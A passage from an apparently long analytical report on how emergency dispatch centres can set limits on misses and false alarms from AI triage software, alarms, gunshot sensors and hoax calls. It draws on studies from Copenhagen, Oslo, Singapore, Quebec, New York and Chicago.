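| 10 | 6.16 (2.7% higher) | 4.8% |
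| 10 | 6.6 (10% higher) | 6.3% |
| 11 | 6.6 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 3.0 | 11.0% |
| 5 | 3.3 (10% higher) | 13.6% |

If a service has ten ambulances and handles six jobs an hour, or 144 a day, a 10% rise in load increases the time when no ambulance is free by almost half. The number of jobs a day that come in when every ambulance is busy rises from about six to nine. Even if the extra jobs are false alarms, the three additional people left without an ambulance may have real emergencies. Small fleets have less slack, and five ambulances with half the load are all busy more than twice as often as ten.

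Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if Copenhagen's operators had obeyed every alert, they would have sent 2.7% more ambulances with lights and sirens, the figure used in the table. They would have sent 1,519 more ambulances and recognised 54 more cardiac arrests, or about 28 ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. The 4.8% illustrates the effect on a ten-ambulance service, so it does not predict what would happen in Copenhagen, whose service is a different size.

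The formula assumes that calls arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate. A motorway pile-up breaks that assumption. It also assumes that any ambulance can take any job and that a call goes to another service if no ambulance is free. Jobs can vary in length, as long as the average is right. In practice, many callers wait for the next free ambulance, and the backlog makes later callers more likely to wait too. Under Erlang C, the related formula for queues, 10% of callers have to wait at a load of 6 and 17% at a load of 6.6.

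Patients can suffer even when only the nearest ambulance is busy, because a farther one takes longer to arrive. In *Using machine learning to assess the extent of busy ambulances*, Næss, Krüger and colleagues (2024) studied 216,787 acute incidents in Central Norway and estimated a 26.7% chance that an ambulance that would normally have responded was already busy. Each 10-percentage-point rise in that chance was associated with a delay of 0.60 minutes overall, 0.81 minutes in rural areas and 0.30 minutes in towns. At the rate found in Japan for cardiac arrest, a 0.60-minute delay would lower the odds of a good recovery by about 7%. The chance of a busy ambulance ranged from 12% between 7 and 8 a.m. to 33% between 2 and 3 p.m., so a daily average can hide the hours when false alarms do the most harm.

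A dispatcher can reduce the harm from wrongly prioritised calls by choosing carefully which ambulance to send. McLay and Mayorga (2013), in *A model for optimally dispatching ambulances to emergency calls with classification errors*, looked for dispatch rules that keep truly high-risk patients within reach of an ambulance even when some calls are given the wrong priority. A centre with such rules might tolerate more false alarms, but it would need to test the rules and the software together.

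### How accurate dispatch is without AI

The error rates of dispatch without AI are the fairest starting point for a limit. On the Copenhagen calls, operators working without the program recognised 77.5% of cardiac arrests, compared with the program's 85.0%. The operators raised false alarms less often, with a specificity of 99.6%, and 55.8% of the arrests they suspected were real.

On these figures, the program would catch about 83 more arrests than the operators but raise about 3,700 more false alarms, or about 44 for each extra arrest. If it replaced the operators' judgement, it would therefore do better only if a miss were more than 44 times as harmful as a false alarm. At the ratio of 50 used above, it would do only slightly better. In the trial, where the program only advised operators, its alerts did not significantly improve their recognition of arrests.

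*EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway* (Nilsbakken, Wisborg and colleagues, 2025) compared the priority Oslo's dispatch centre gave patients against the injuries hospitals later recorded. The centre gave high priority to 85% of patients with severe injuries and 89% of those with minor injuries, so specificity was only 11%. Among the high-priority patients with severe or minor injuries, 38% were severely injured.

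The 11% covers only patients in the registry. Those with minor injuries were included only if a hospital had called out its trauma team for them or they had certain penetrating wounds, such as a stab wound to the torso. Someone with a sprained ankle who correctly got low priority and a routine appointment would not appear, so specificity across all injury calls was probably higher. A supplier that measured 60% specificity on ordinary calls therefore could not claim to have done better than Oslo.

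The Oslo figures are more useful for showing whom dispatch misses. More than half of the under-triaged patients were over 66, and about half had suffered a low-energy fall, such as one from standing height. After adjustment for other factors, women had 81% higher odds than men of wrongly receiving low priority. Software that learned from these past priorities could repeat the errors and still match the centre's overall sensitivity. The limit on misses therefore needs to apply to each of these groups separately.

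A system can also improve one error rate while worsening the other. *Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model for Emergency Medical Services* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2023) describes a model built in Singapore to reduce over-triage while keeping under-triage at the operators' level. It did both on its training data. On new cases, over-triage fell from the operators' 45.7% to 31.1%, but under-triage rose from 6.7% to 8.1%. The paper calls the two under-triage rates similar, but across the 190,000 calls that Singapore's ambulance crews respond to each year, the difference would mean about 2,700 more under-triaged patients. The model avoids about ten over-triage errors for each under-triage error it adds, so the trade is worthwhile only if an under-triage error does less than about ten times as much harm as an over-triage error.

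Chatbots can err heavily toward over-triage. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 763 of 786 errors were over-triage and 23 were under-triage. The chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. A low miss rate may therefore reflect caution more than skill, so a supplier should have to report its miss rate and over-triage rate at the same threshold.

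### What counts as over-triage

Those rates are hard to compare because researchers define "over-triage" differently. Nilsbakken and colleagues define it as the share of patients with minor injuries who received high priority (1 − specificity), and report 89%. Others define it as the share of high-priority patients who did not need that priority (1 − PPV), which is 62% for the same Oslo patients. Wang and colleagues instead divide the errors by all cases.

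There can be a good reason to use 1 − PPV to measure over-triage. *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol* uses it because the hospital treats about 3,400 people a year with minor injuries whom staff would rarely consider for a trauma team, and counting them all as correct decisions would make over-triage look very low. The definition of a serious case matters just as much. In *Calculating trauma triage precision*, over-triage ranged from 57.5% to 89.4% among the same patients, depending on what counted as major trauma.

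The largest recent comparison has this problem too. Nicoletta and colleagues studied 96,099 ambulance dispatches around Quebec City. Dispatchers there question callers using the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), called AMPDS in Britain, but the region assigns its own priorities to the codes. The researchers compared those priorities with paramedics' decisions on whether patients needed urgent transport to hospital. Quebec's priorities had a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 25.0%. The standard MPDS priorities would have had a sensitivity of 90.0% and a specificity of 32.6%.

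The study defines over-triage as 1 − specificity, but its published rates match 1 − PPV. The difference is small for Quebec's priorities (75.7% published, 75.0% by the formula) but larger for standard MPDS (74.7% published, 67.4% by the formula). The study also defines under-triage as the share of urgent patients who got low priority, but its published rates match the share of low-priority patients who turned out to be urgent. For standard MPDS, the published under-triage rate is 7.2%, while the formula gives 10.0%.

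The choice can even reverse which conditions look dangerous, as these rates, calculated from the study's counts, show.

| Complaint | Urgent patients given low priority | Low-priority patients who were urgent | Stable patients given high priority | High-priority patients who were stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic reaction | 5% | 18% | 80% | 47% |
| Abdominal pain | 36% | 7% | 52% | 90% |
| Falls | 19% | 7% | 73% | 90% |
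| Diabetic problems | 18% | 16% | 65% | 68% |

In the study, allergic reactions have one of the highest under-triage rates, at 18%, even though dispatch gave high priority to 95% of urgent allergic reactions. The rate for abdominal pain is only 7%, but more than a third of urgent patients with abdominal pain received low priority. The first column of percentages shows which patients dispatch fails most often.

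The organisation responsible for MPDS objected to the study for a different reason. In *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error*, Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025) argue that the study wrongly grouped three priority levels as "urgent" and then called every stable patient in them over-triaged. They give the example of someone over 35 with chest pain and no other symptoms, who they say needs a prompt examination by a skilled crew, whatever the crew finds. The recommended response to that code does not use lights and sirens. Scott and colleagues want services to judge each code separately and to offer more kinds of response.

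Scott and colleagues' argument is partly right, though they are defending their own product. An operator who sends help for chest pain has not made a mistake if the patient's heart turns out to be healthy. But the study's figures weaken the complaint about grouping. Even at Quebec's highest priority, reserved for immediate threats to life, paramedics judged 51% of patients stable. Leaving out the broadest of the urgent levels raised specificity only to 42.4%.

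An ambulance sent to a patient who doesn't need it is unavailable for other calls, even if sending it was reasonable. A centre should therefore keep two counts. The first is of calls where the priority was wrong given what the caller said, which a reviewer can judge from the recording. The second is of all trips where the patient did not need the response sent. Better software can reduce the first count, but the number of ambulances still available depends on the second.

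### Writing the limits

Lee and colleagues recommend setting acceptable performance separately for each dispatch task. A single limit for all emergencies would let good results on common complaints hide failures on rare ones. The consequences of misses and false alarms also differ between tasks, particularly outside medical dispatch.

| Emergency | What counts as a miss | Main cost of a false alarm | What to count each shift |
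|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | An arrest that a registry later confirms and the system did not flag | Operator's attention, and an ambulance | False alerts, and extra ambulances sent |
| Serious injury in an older person | A severe injury given low priority | An ambulance needed elsewhere | High-priority trips for minor injuries |
| Armed violence | A real weapon or attack given routine priority | Danger to people at the address, and officers' time | Armed responses that found no threat |
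| Building fire | A real fire sent no engine or too few | Engines away from their stations | Hours that engines spent on false alarms |

A written limit should state the outcome that decides whether the system was right, the denominator, the period, and the groups that need separate results. For cardiac arrest, a centre like Copenhagen's might require that, over a year, the system flag at least 80% of arrests that the national registry later confirms, and do no worse than operators alone for older patients or callers who speak little Danish. The system would be allowed at most 30 false alerts per 1,000 calls, and a supervisor would investigate any 12-hour shift with ten or more. These numbers are only examples, but they are close to what the program and the operators achieved.

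The limit per shift accounts for how many false alerts operators have to handle, which a rate per 1,000 calls does not show. Copenhagen takes about 130,000 emergency calls a year. At the program's measured rates, an average 12-hour shift would bring one true alert and between four and five false ones across the whole centre. If a storm doubled the calls but the rate stayed the same, the system would still meet the limit per 1,000 calls, while operators would deal with about nine false alerts during their busiest shift. On a quiet night, a fault could double the false-alarm rate without producing enough alerts to breach the shift limit, so the centre needs both limits.

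Shift limits also have to allow for chance. If false alerts occur at random and average 4.6 a shift, about one shift in 50 will have ten or more, which is slightly more than once a month. A lower limit would lead staff to investigate more chance variation. Misses are too rare to judge by the shift. The program would miss about one arrest every three days, so most shifts would have none even if it was working badly. Staff should review every known miss and calculate the rate over months.

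Software that ranks waiting callers needs a limit on waiting time too. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) reports that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in the cost of the delays they cause. Kellogg Insight's *How a Different AI Approach Can Cut the Queue* (2026) describes a similar result with 112,120 chest X-rays. Training software to rank patients directly by urgency cut the total cost of waiting by more than 30% compared with having it diagnose them first. A dispatch center could require that 99% of callers with life-threatening emergencies reach a person within a set time, measured when the queue is full.

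For vehicles, the centre can first decide how often an ambulance must be free, then calculate how many false alarms that allows. *Enhanced coverage by integrating site interdependencies in capacitated EMS location models* describes planning rules that require at least one unit to be free with a stated probability. If the ten-ambulance service sets that probability at 95%, the Erlang formula shows that its load can rise from 6 to about 6.22 before it breaks the rule. Over a 12-hour shift, the difference is 2.6 ambulance-hours, enough for five false alarms that each occupy a crew for half an hour. The calculation should use the load in the busiest hours. If that is already 6.6, the service breaks the rule even without the software, and it has no room for extra false alarms until it adds an ambulance.

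## False alarms from sensors, phones and alarm systems

Limits on false alarms also have to cover automatic alerts from devices. Burglar alarms, phones, cars, rooftop microphones and school cameras can lead an operator to send help, and CISA also describes wildfire sensors that can send thermal images to a 911 system. An outside company usually controls the software in these devices, so the dispatch centre cannot adjust the threshold for triggering an alert.

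An operator who doubts a caller can ask another question, but a device sends only the facts its maker chose, and there may be nobody beside it to answer. Devices of the same model also share the same faults. Suppose 100,000 phones in a county each make one false crash call every ten years, a rate few owners would complain about. The dispatch centre would get about 27 false calls a day. If a software update tripled that rate, the centre would get about 82 the next day.

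### Burglar and fire alarms

Nearly all burglar alarm calls to police are false. Seattle received about 13,000 from monitoring companies in 2023, and fewer than 4% had a confirmed crime that led to an arrest or a written report, according to the Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms*. Pittsburgh had nearly 9,100 calls that year. Of these, 39 (0.43%) led to a police report, and six (about one in 1,500) involved a real alarm, a break-in under way or a suspect nearby, according to CBS News' *Pittsburgh police to change burglar call response, saying "overwhelming majority" are false*.

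Both counts depend on what officers found. An alarm that scares off a burglar who leaves no trace looks the same as one set off by a forgetful employee. The true share of real alarms is therefore probably somewhat higher, but there is no sign that it is high enough to justify sending every car at top speed. False alarms can still create a large workload. In Salt Lake City, they once made up 12% of all dispatched calls, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing (2001).

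These percentages do not apply to fire alarms. A smoke detector that reacts to burnt toast has detected real smoke, and people may be asleep in the building when it sounds. A centre should separately count alarms caused by fires, by harmless smoke or steam, and by equipment faults, because each has a different remedy.

### Phones, watches and cars

Some phones and watches call for help when they sense a crash or a fall, and a Google watch can now do so when it detects that the wearer's pulse has stopped. Route Fifty's *Call centers continue to field AI-generated 911 calls* reports that dispatchers in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, received more than 300 accidental alerts in one weekend in 2023. This figure shows the workload but not the share of alerts that were false, because there is no matching count of real emergencies that devices reported that weekend. The same article cites a forecast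 that connected devices and AI assistants would generate 33% of emergency calls by 2026.

New car models in the European Union must be able to place an emergency call, or eCall, after a crash. Some call the emergency number 112 directly, while others go through a service centre that the car maker uses. Brune, Haut and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of dispatching after motor vehicle accidents*, studied 1,546 ambulance missions to crashes in Essen, Germany, in 2023. Service centres had reported 111 of them.

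Dispatch took an average of 2 minutes 41 seconds after a service-centre call, compared with 1 minute 39 seconds after other calls. The service centres used a non-priority phone line, and staff may have had to convert map coordinates into a street address. The delay remained when the researchers compared only crashes with two patients, or only those with one or none. Timing started when the dispatch centre answered, so the study could not measure any time saved if the car called sooner than a dazed driver would have.

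Crews also needed extra units more often after service-centre calls, in 23.4% of missions compared with 9% after other calls. Brune and colleagues interpret this as under-triage, but by their counts, 83% of the service-centre crashes had at least two patients, compared with 11% of the others. Crashes with more patients need more ambulances, whoever reports them. The study did not measure false alarms, because it included only calls that led to an ambulance mission.

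### Gunshot sensors

ShotSpotter, the gunshot detector that draws most of the public debate, uses microphones mounted high above the street. At least three must pick up the same sound before the software locates it. A reviewer at the manufacturer, SoundThinking, then listens to a short recording and decides whether to alert the police, usually within a minute, according to the company's *San Francisco’s Biannual Audit of ShotSpotter Technology*.

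New York City police officers responded to 940 gunfire alerts in June 2023, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*. They confirmed 122 shootings (13%), using evidence such as a victim, a witness, video, a shell casing or a 911 call. They classed 47 alerts (5%) as unfounded, for example because the noise came from firecrackers. They classed the other 771 (82%) as unconfirmed, meaning they found too little evidence to say that anyone had fired a gun.

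SoundThinking called the auditor's treatment of unconfirmed alerts a "central flaw", replying that people who fire guns do not wait at the scene and often pick up the casings. The company is right that an unconfirmed alert may be real, but missing evidence does not show that it is. The positive predictive value in June could have been anywhere from 13%, if every unconfirmed alert was false, to 95%, if every one was real. SoundThinking claims 97% accuracy across its police customers and says that an outside firm verified it, according to ASIS International's *NYPD Officers Responding Unconfirmed Gunshots*. If accuracy means the share of alerts that are real, New York's figure that month was below 97% even if every unconfirmed alert was real.

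Officers spent about 427 hours that month, not counting travel, on unfounded and unconfirmed alerts. For a dispatcher, that time is lost even if some of the unconfirmed alerts were real gunfire. But officers responded to alerts 1 minute 38 seconds faster on average than to 911 calls about outdoor gunfire, and nobody called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings.

New York's contract measured the system by dividing the number of alerts by the number of alerts plus missed shootings, with a target of 90%, and set no limit on false alarms. This formula counts every alert as a success, so false alerts raise the score. In February 2022 the sensors in Manhattan produced 105 alerts and the system missed 30 shootings, for a score of 78%. Another 165 alerts, all of them false, would have raised the score to 90%. In the first half of 2023 every borough scored above 90%, while officers confirmed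 between 8% and 13% of alerts each month. In its defence, SoundThinking (2024) cited its results against the 90% standard, which does not measure the share of alerts that are false.

People also mistake other loud bangs for gunfire, so 911 calls make a useful comparison. In Pittsburgh, police classed 25% of ShotSpotter alerts as unfounded, compared with 24% of 911 calls about gunfire, according to the City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025). In Kansas City, alerts were 15% more likely than 911 calls to be unfounded, according to a summary from the US Office of Justice Programs. The Pittsburgh report also describes 63% of alerts as "productive", but in most of those cases officers decided that no police report was needed, and only 16% of all alerts led to one.

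Even if the sensors are as accurate as callers, they add trips for officers. Chicago gave every ShotSpotter alert its top ordinary priority and sent officers to about 70 a day. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Topper and Ferrazares (2026) used the gradual rollout of sensors across the city's police districts to estimate the effect on calls unrelated to gunfire. For these calls, dispatch took 22% longer, officers took 13% longer to arrive, and an arrest was 9% less likely. In an earlier draft, Topper and Ferrazares (2024) put the delay in arrival at about two minutes for urgent calls and found larger delays when fewer officers were on duty. Arrival times were missing for about 45% of calls, so the dispatch estimate is more reliable.

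Chicago switched off its gunshot sensors in September 2024. Over the next six months, response times to the most urgent calls fell by 4.2 minutes in the areas that had lost them, about twice the improvement elsewhere, according to the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*. Only the difference, roughly two minutes, could be due to removing the sensors. It is close to the delay that Topper and Ferrazares found when the sensors arrived. SoundThinking objects in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that the analysis had no peer review and ignored the seasons. The second objection has some merit, because the analysis compared spring and summer with autumn and winter, and summer may strain violent neighbourhoods more than others. The lead researcher told the city council that he had not meant to "establish definitive causation", according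 to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026). He also left out calls about gunshots, because police data did not always separate them from sensor alerts (WTTW News, *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides*, 2026), so his result can't show whether help took longer to reach shooting victims after the sensors were switched off.

### The cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School

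When gun-detection cameras raise a false alarm, armed officers may confront the person in the picture. At 7:04 p.m. on 20 October 2025, the Omnilert program flagged a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Safety staff reviewed the image and cancelled the alert by 7:06, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). But at 7:17 the principal reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The student, Taki Allen, told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and found only a bag of Doritos.

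A state inspector general later explained how the principal had missed the cancellation. The alert came as a text message with a link to a video, and a user who enlarged the image on a phone could overlook the next text. The inspector recommended that the district review how many people get alerts (fifteen received this one), have everyone use the same app, and train executives and police twice a year, The Baltimore Banner reported.

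Human review is the usual safeguard against a false match, and here it worked within two minutes. The danger arose afterwards because the cancelled machine alert reached the police as a report from a person. An operator who hears about a gun at a school with such cameras should ask whether anyone has seen it directly, and check with the reviewing staff while units are on the way. Testers should also cancel some practice alerts and confirm that everyone who received them sees the cancellation.

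The district had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to police. The rest were not necessarily all false alarms, since a correct alert, such as one for the gun on a police officer's belt, may need no response. Even so, the district depended on reviewers for almost all the filtering. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*, while the inspector pointed to the position of his hand. If the company and the inspector cannot agree on the cause, a centre should not assume that the company can prevent another such error.

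### Ways to reduce the load

The mildest remedy is to phone the owner before sending help. Some American cities require alarm companies to try two phone numbers before they call the police. *Responses to the Problem of False Burglar Alarms*, an older police guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reports that this cuts false alarm calls by around 25% to 40%. The calls take time, though, and an owner on holiday may not know whether someone is breaking in. When the alert comes from a phone or watch, the operator can ring the wearer, but an unconscious person won't answer, so operators should never close a crash or cardiac alert just because nobody picked up.

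A centre can also wait for a second, independent source. If New York had required a 911 call before sending officers to a gunshot alert, it would have delayed or lost the response to at least 33 of June's 122 confirmed shootings, or 27%. The real share is probably higher, because a 911 call was one way to confirm a shooting, so unreported shots were more likely to stay unconfirmed. The second source also has to be reliable. In the four places that the police guide lists, 80% to 96% of the alarms that companies passed on were false, even though the companies had listened through microphones in the building before calling.

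Under verified response rules, police answer a burglar alarm only if a guard, a camera or another accepted source shows evidence of a crime. Cities that adopted such rules typically saw alarm calls fall by around 90%, and Salt Lake City freed up police time equal to five full-time officers. Sandy Springs, Georgia, went from a little under 200 alarm calls a week to 32 in the first 60 days, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Verification rule cuts down on false calls in Sandy Springs*. These figures leave out burglaries that police reached late because they waited for a guard to check. Sandy Springs exempted panic, hold-up, medical and fire alarms, where a delay could be fatal. Keefer (2024), writing on behalf of the alarm industry in *Some Cities Are Requiring Alarm Verification for Response*, complained that Seattle introduced its rule with less than three weeks' notice and no public hearings.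 Owners need longer than that to add a camera or hire a guard.

Lowering the initial priority of unverified alarms is easier to introduce. Pittsburgh decided to keep high priority for verified burglar alarms and rank the others lower. The number of calls stays the same, but unverified alarms no longer pull officers away from more urgent work. However, a real break-in at a building with no camera waits longest on the busiest nights. Delaying the response to a gunshot alert could do much more harm, because a victim may be bleeding.

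Fines for repeated false alarms do not directly delay a response, though they might make a frightened shopkeeper hesitate to press a panic button. Their effect tends to fade, and cities may collect only about 60% of them. Los Angeles did better by raising fines, ending responses after two false alarms in 12 months, and then requiring verification. Its alarm calls fell by about half in 2005.

The two-alarm rule applies to each source separately, which makes sense when a few addresses cause a large share of the false alarms. One address in Pittsburgh produced 81 calls, according to CBS News. The risk is a real burglary at an address that has used up its allowance. *Bill B-63* (Casto and Landon, 2026) reports that Fresno, California, repealed its own cap in January 2026 because it conflicted with a police policy of treating every alarm as a crime in progress. The city gave no count of burglaries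 that the cap had affected. For medical devices, a centre should investigate any device that reaches the limit but keep answering its calls.

### Admitting a new alarm source

A centre needs to be able to recognise alerts from a new source before it accepts them. According to NSI (2026), a body that certifies security companies, British police give each monitored alarm system a registration number, which the monitoring company must quote when it reports a confirmed activation. In Essen, the centre could not distinguish a car's direct call to 112 from any other call, so it could not measure the cars' false alarm rate or set a limit for it.

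The source should then go through a trial, and for the first few weeks staff can log its alerts without acting on them, to learn how many arrive and when. Most alerts will stay unconfirmed unless someone visits the scene, so the centre should next send units to a random sample. People at the remaining addresses are no worse off than before the source existed, provided operators still respond to ordinary calls from there. About 300 checked alerts are enough to estimate a 10% confirmation rate to within three or four percentage points. The trial should also include the conditions most likely to fool the device, such as fireworks for a microphone or a roller coaster for a crash detector.

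Staff should record each checked alert as real, false or unconfirmed, and write down what evidence each label requires. They can then report the false alarm rate as a range, as was done in New York, by counting all unconfirmed alerts first as false and then as real. They should also search other calls for emergencies that the alert source missed, since a source that sends few alerts can have few false alarms and still miss real emergencies.

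Before the trial starts, the centre and the supplier should agree a limit on unfounded and unconfirmed alerts, set partly in officer-hours and partly as the share of alerts that officers confirm. In New York, an unfounded or unconfirmed alert took about 31 minutes at the scene. A centre that sends two officers to each alert and can spare 20 officer-hours a week could handle about 19 such alerts a week, or fewer once travel time is included. For the share confirmed, the contract needs a clear definition. Chicago has asked bidders for a new gunshot system to report incidents within 60 seconds and with 95% accuracy, according to WTTW News. The contract must define what the 95% is a percentage of, or a supplier could meet the requirement with a formula like New York's.

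Finally, the agreement should let a duty supervisor disconnect the source at any hour without the supplier's consent. It should also specify where the alerts go after that, such as a log that staff check when they have time, and what the supplier must do to be reconnected. NSI describes a British rule that cut the police response after four false calls in 12 months and restored it after three months without one. According to NSI's list of changes for 2025, police no longer use the middle response level that rule relied on, so a centre should adopt the principle rather than the exact numbers.

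Disconnecting gunshot sensors also carries risks. In Pittsburgh, 911 calls about gunfire fell by half after the sensors were installed. If residents stopped calling because they relied on the sensors, the centre would have to tell them to start calling again before it switched the sensors off.

After a software update, the source should go through another, shorter trial, and the supplier should have to announce the update in advance. Daily counts of false calls can reveal an unannounced update. With an average of 27 false calls a day, as in the invented county, the count would exceed 43 by chance less than once a year, so a day with 82 should prompt a call to the maker. For phones, that call may be all a centre can do, because it has no contract with the manufacturer and cannot disconnect phones that use the same emergency lines as everyone else.

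## Hoax calls and swatting

Hoax callers deliberately invent emergencies, and choose ones too serious for operators to risk ignoring, whereas gunshot sensors raise false alarms by mistaking other noises for gunfire. In swatting, the caller falsely reports violence to send armed police to a chosen place, often someone's home.

CISA's *Managing Swatting in Your Center*, a poster for American operators, advises them to treat any call as legitimate until they have proof that it isn't. Dispatch centres cannot give up this rule, because operators cannot see what is happening at the address and someone could die while they doubt a true report. A hoaxer can therefore exploit the rule with any story that the operator cannot rule out.

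Hoax callers usually report a gunman, a bomb or hostages, according to the Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026). They look up relatives' names and the layout of the victim's house, and can make the victim's number appear on the operator's screen, which is called spoofing. Some groups sell swatting for around $50 to $75. In February 2026, a man using an internet phone service told an American police agency that he had just shot his wife. Deputies found no sign of a shooting at the address, which belonged to an employee of an online gaming company. The employee had been swatted before, and a police department in another state had received a similar call from the same number.

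The greatest danger comes when police arrive, because officers expect a killer and the resident has no idea why armed people are outside. CISA adds that a swatting call may come before a call flood, a mass of calls that blocks the centre's lines.

Dispatch software can make a hoax more effective. A program that raises an alert at the word "hostage", or moves violent reports to the front of the queue, will respond the same way when the report is false. Hoaxers who use internet phones often cannot reach a distant centre through 911, so they dial its non-emergency number. AI assistants now answer many of those lines. An assistant should transfer the call at once, along with the caller's number and the line the call came in on, which are two of the few clues available to the operator. Testers can check this by placing simulated hoax calls.

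### What the 2026 survey found

The alliance, which the dispatch-software company Motorola Solutions runs, worked with APCO International, an association of dispatch professionals, to survey people in the field between December 2025 and January 2026. Of 766 respondents, 641 (84%) reported at least one swatting incident in the previous year. Of those, 473 reported one to five incidents, 100 reported six to ten, and 68 reported more than ten. Another 65 reported none, and 60 could not say because their centres had no way to count.

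These figures do not show that hoaxers targeted 84% of American centres. The alliance counts each response as a centre, but APCO International's *Understanding the Growing Threat of Swatting* describes the respondents as 766 professionals, so two colleagues could have reported the same hoax. Respondents also chose to take part, and people who have dealt with a hoax have more reason to answer than those who have not. The invitation went to APCO members and industry contacts, and Motorola Solutions advertised the survey in *The Evolution of Swatting*.

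The alliance argues that the true numbers are almost certainly higher, because some centres cannot track hoaxes. Poor records do leave some out, and centres often log swatting under broad labels such as "false alarm". But self-selection inflates the figures, and nobody can tell from the survey which effect is larger. The survey is more useful for estimating how many hoaxes a single centre receives. Most respondents reported a handful a year, so an operator may go a long time between them.

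Respondents named caller ID spoofing (549) and internet phone services (466) as barriers to checking calls. An operator who rings back a spoofed number may reach the victim, or a stranger who knows nothing about the call.

The survey also recorded 262 reports of AI-generated voices. Operators judged this by ear, from a robotic tone, a flat rhythm or odd phrasing, and the survey did not check their judgement against recordings. The count could be too high, because callers can sound robotic over a bad connection or when they use a device to speak. It could also be too low, because a good synthetic voice may not sound robotic.

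The AI Incident Database's *Incident 524* describes Torswats, a seller on the messaging service Telegram who offered swatting calls in synthesised voices in 2023. Some of the calls led to school lockdowns or armed responses. In March 2026, a caller with an AI-generated voice threatened to detonate a bomb unless police paid $10,000.

Sound effects may be harder for operators to dismiss than voices. During a welcome week at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, a caller reported a gunman in the library while AI-generated gunfire played in the background, according to VOLT AI, a company that sells weapon-detection cameras. The call came in on an administrative line, the details were vague, and nobody else had reported a shooting. Several agencies still responded within minutes and buildings were cleared, a reasonable reaction to what the operator could hear.

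### Genuine callers who match the FBI's indicators

Those clues from Chattanooga are on a list of six indicators of swatting that the FBI published in August 2026. The FBI wrote the list for the public and advises people to consider the indicators in context, not individually. A centre that uses the list as a checklist, or buys software that does, needs to know how often genuine callers match it.

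| Indicator | Genuine callers who could match it | When it means more |
|---|---|---|
| An internet or blocked number, or a call to a non-emergency line | An office worker, or someone unsure whether the problem is urgent | The same number has just reported an attack in another town |
| Only one call about the incident | Someone attacked at home, or the first person to report any emergency | The caller describes a shooting in a crowded place, and minutes pass without another call |
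| A call from outside the United States | A relative abroad who was on a video call with the victim | The caller claims to be at the scene |
| Vague or changing details | A child, a visitor, or someone hiding | The caller cannot describe things that anyone there could see |
| Mispronounced local names | A tourist, or someone speaking a second language | The caller claims to have grown up there |
| A calm voice, or a caller who seems to be reading a script | A nurse, or an alarm company employee who really is reading from a screen | Rarely |

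The calm voice is the weakest of the six. In *Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander's emotional stress state* (Tuffley, Folke and colleagues, 2023), trained listeners rated 655 genuine calls about cardiac arrests in the Copenhagen region. They rated 444 of the callers (68%) as not emotionally stressed, even though a worried remark or an affected tone was enough to count as stress. Many of these callers were health workers, but 180 of the 361 callers who were relatives of the patient did not sound stressed either.

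If callers reporting violence behave similarly, a calm voice is only weak evidence of a hoax. Even if every hoaxer sounded calm, a calm voice would multiply the odds of a hoax by only about 1.5 (1 divided by 0.68). Where one report in 100 is a hoax, the probability would rise from 1% to about 1.5%. Witnesses to a shooting may sound more distressed than people beside a collapsed relative, so a centre should check the 0.68 figure against its own violent calls. Hoaxers can also feign distress, and the caller in one Torswats recording sounds panicked.

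Listeners still tend to distrust callers who show little emotion. *This Police Method Is Used to Infer Guilt From 911 Calls* (Sanford, 2026) describes experiments in which the psychologist Jessica Salerno and her colleagues played the same 911 script with different amounts of emotion. Police officers and members of the public were more suspicious of callers who showed little, and moderate emotion was not enough to reassure the officers. With real calls, low emotion raised suspicion whether courts later convicted or cleared the caller. In *The (Mis)utilization of Cues During Deception Detection in 911 Homicide Calls*, Markey, Feeney and colleagues (2022) report that 93 people who judged calls from a set of 110 could not detect deception accurately.

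Both groups studied whether callers were lying about real crimes, not whether a crime had happened. Their findings still matter for hoax detection, because a detector trained on calls that operators found suspicious may flag callers for staying calm.

Vague answers are slightly more informative, but they are also common in real emergencies. According to *Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, a review of research on how call-takers recognise cardiac arrest, relatives could adequately describe what had happened in only 54% of cases. CISA suggests repeating questions to expose inconsistencies and asking why there is no background noise. But someone hiding in a wardrobe from an intruder would also have a quiet background, and might not dare to answer. The alliance recommends asking for small physical details of the place. This seems a better test, although a hoaxer who has studied photographs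 of the house may pass it.

Several indicators together are stronger evidence of a hoax than one, but weaker than adding them up would suggest, because they often have the same cause. A tourist might call through an internet phone service, have a foreign number, mispronounce the street and be unable to say where they are. All four indicators come from being a tourist, but software that gives a point for each would rate this caller as a likely hoaxer.

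Call patterns across dispatch centres are probably a more reliable sign of a hoax than anything in the caller's voice. Hoaxers often work through a list of targets, whereas a genuine caller has little reason to report attacks in two distant towns within an hour. In 2025, a group called Purgatory used Google Voice numbers to swat ten American universities. The New Mexico Public Education Department's *Characteristics of Swatting Calls* (2024) advises staff to report each call immediately to a fusion centre, a state office that shares intelligence between agencies, because hoaxes usually come in clusters.

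Few centres can see such a pattern in time. In the survey, 598 respondents reported hoaxes to local investigators after the event, but only 152 told the FBI, and 277 said that no outside body tracked their incidents. A shared live list of phone numbers used in hoaxes would help, as long as operators did not trust a call just because its number was not listed, since hoaxers can get a new number in seconds.

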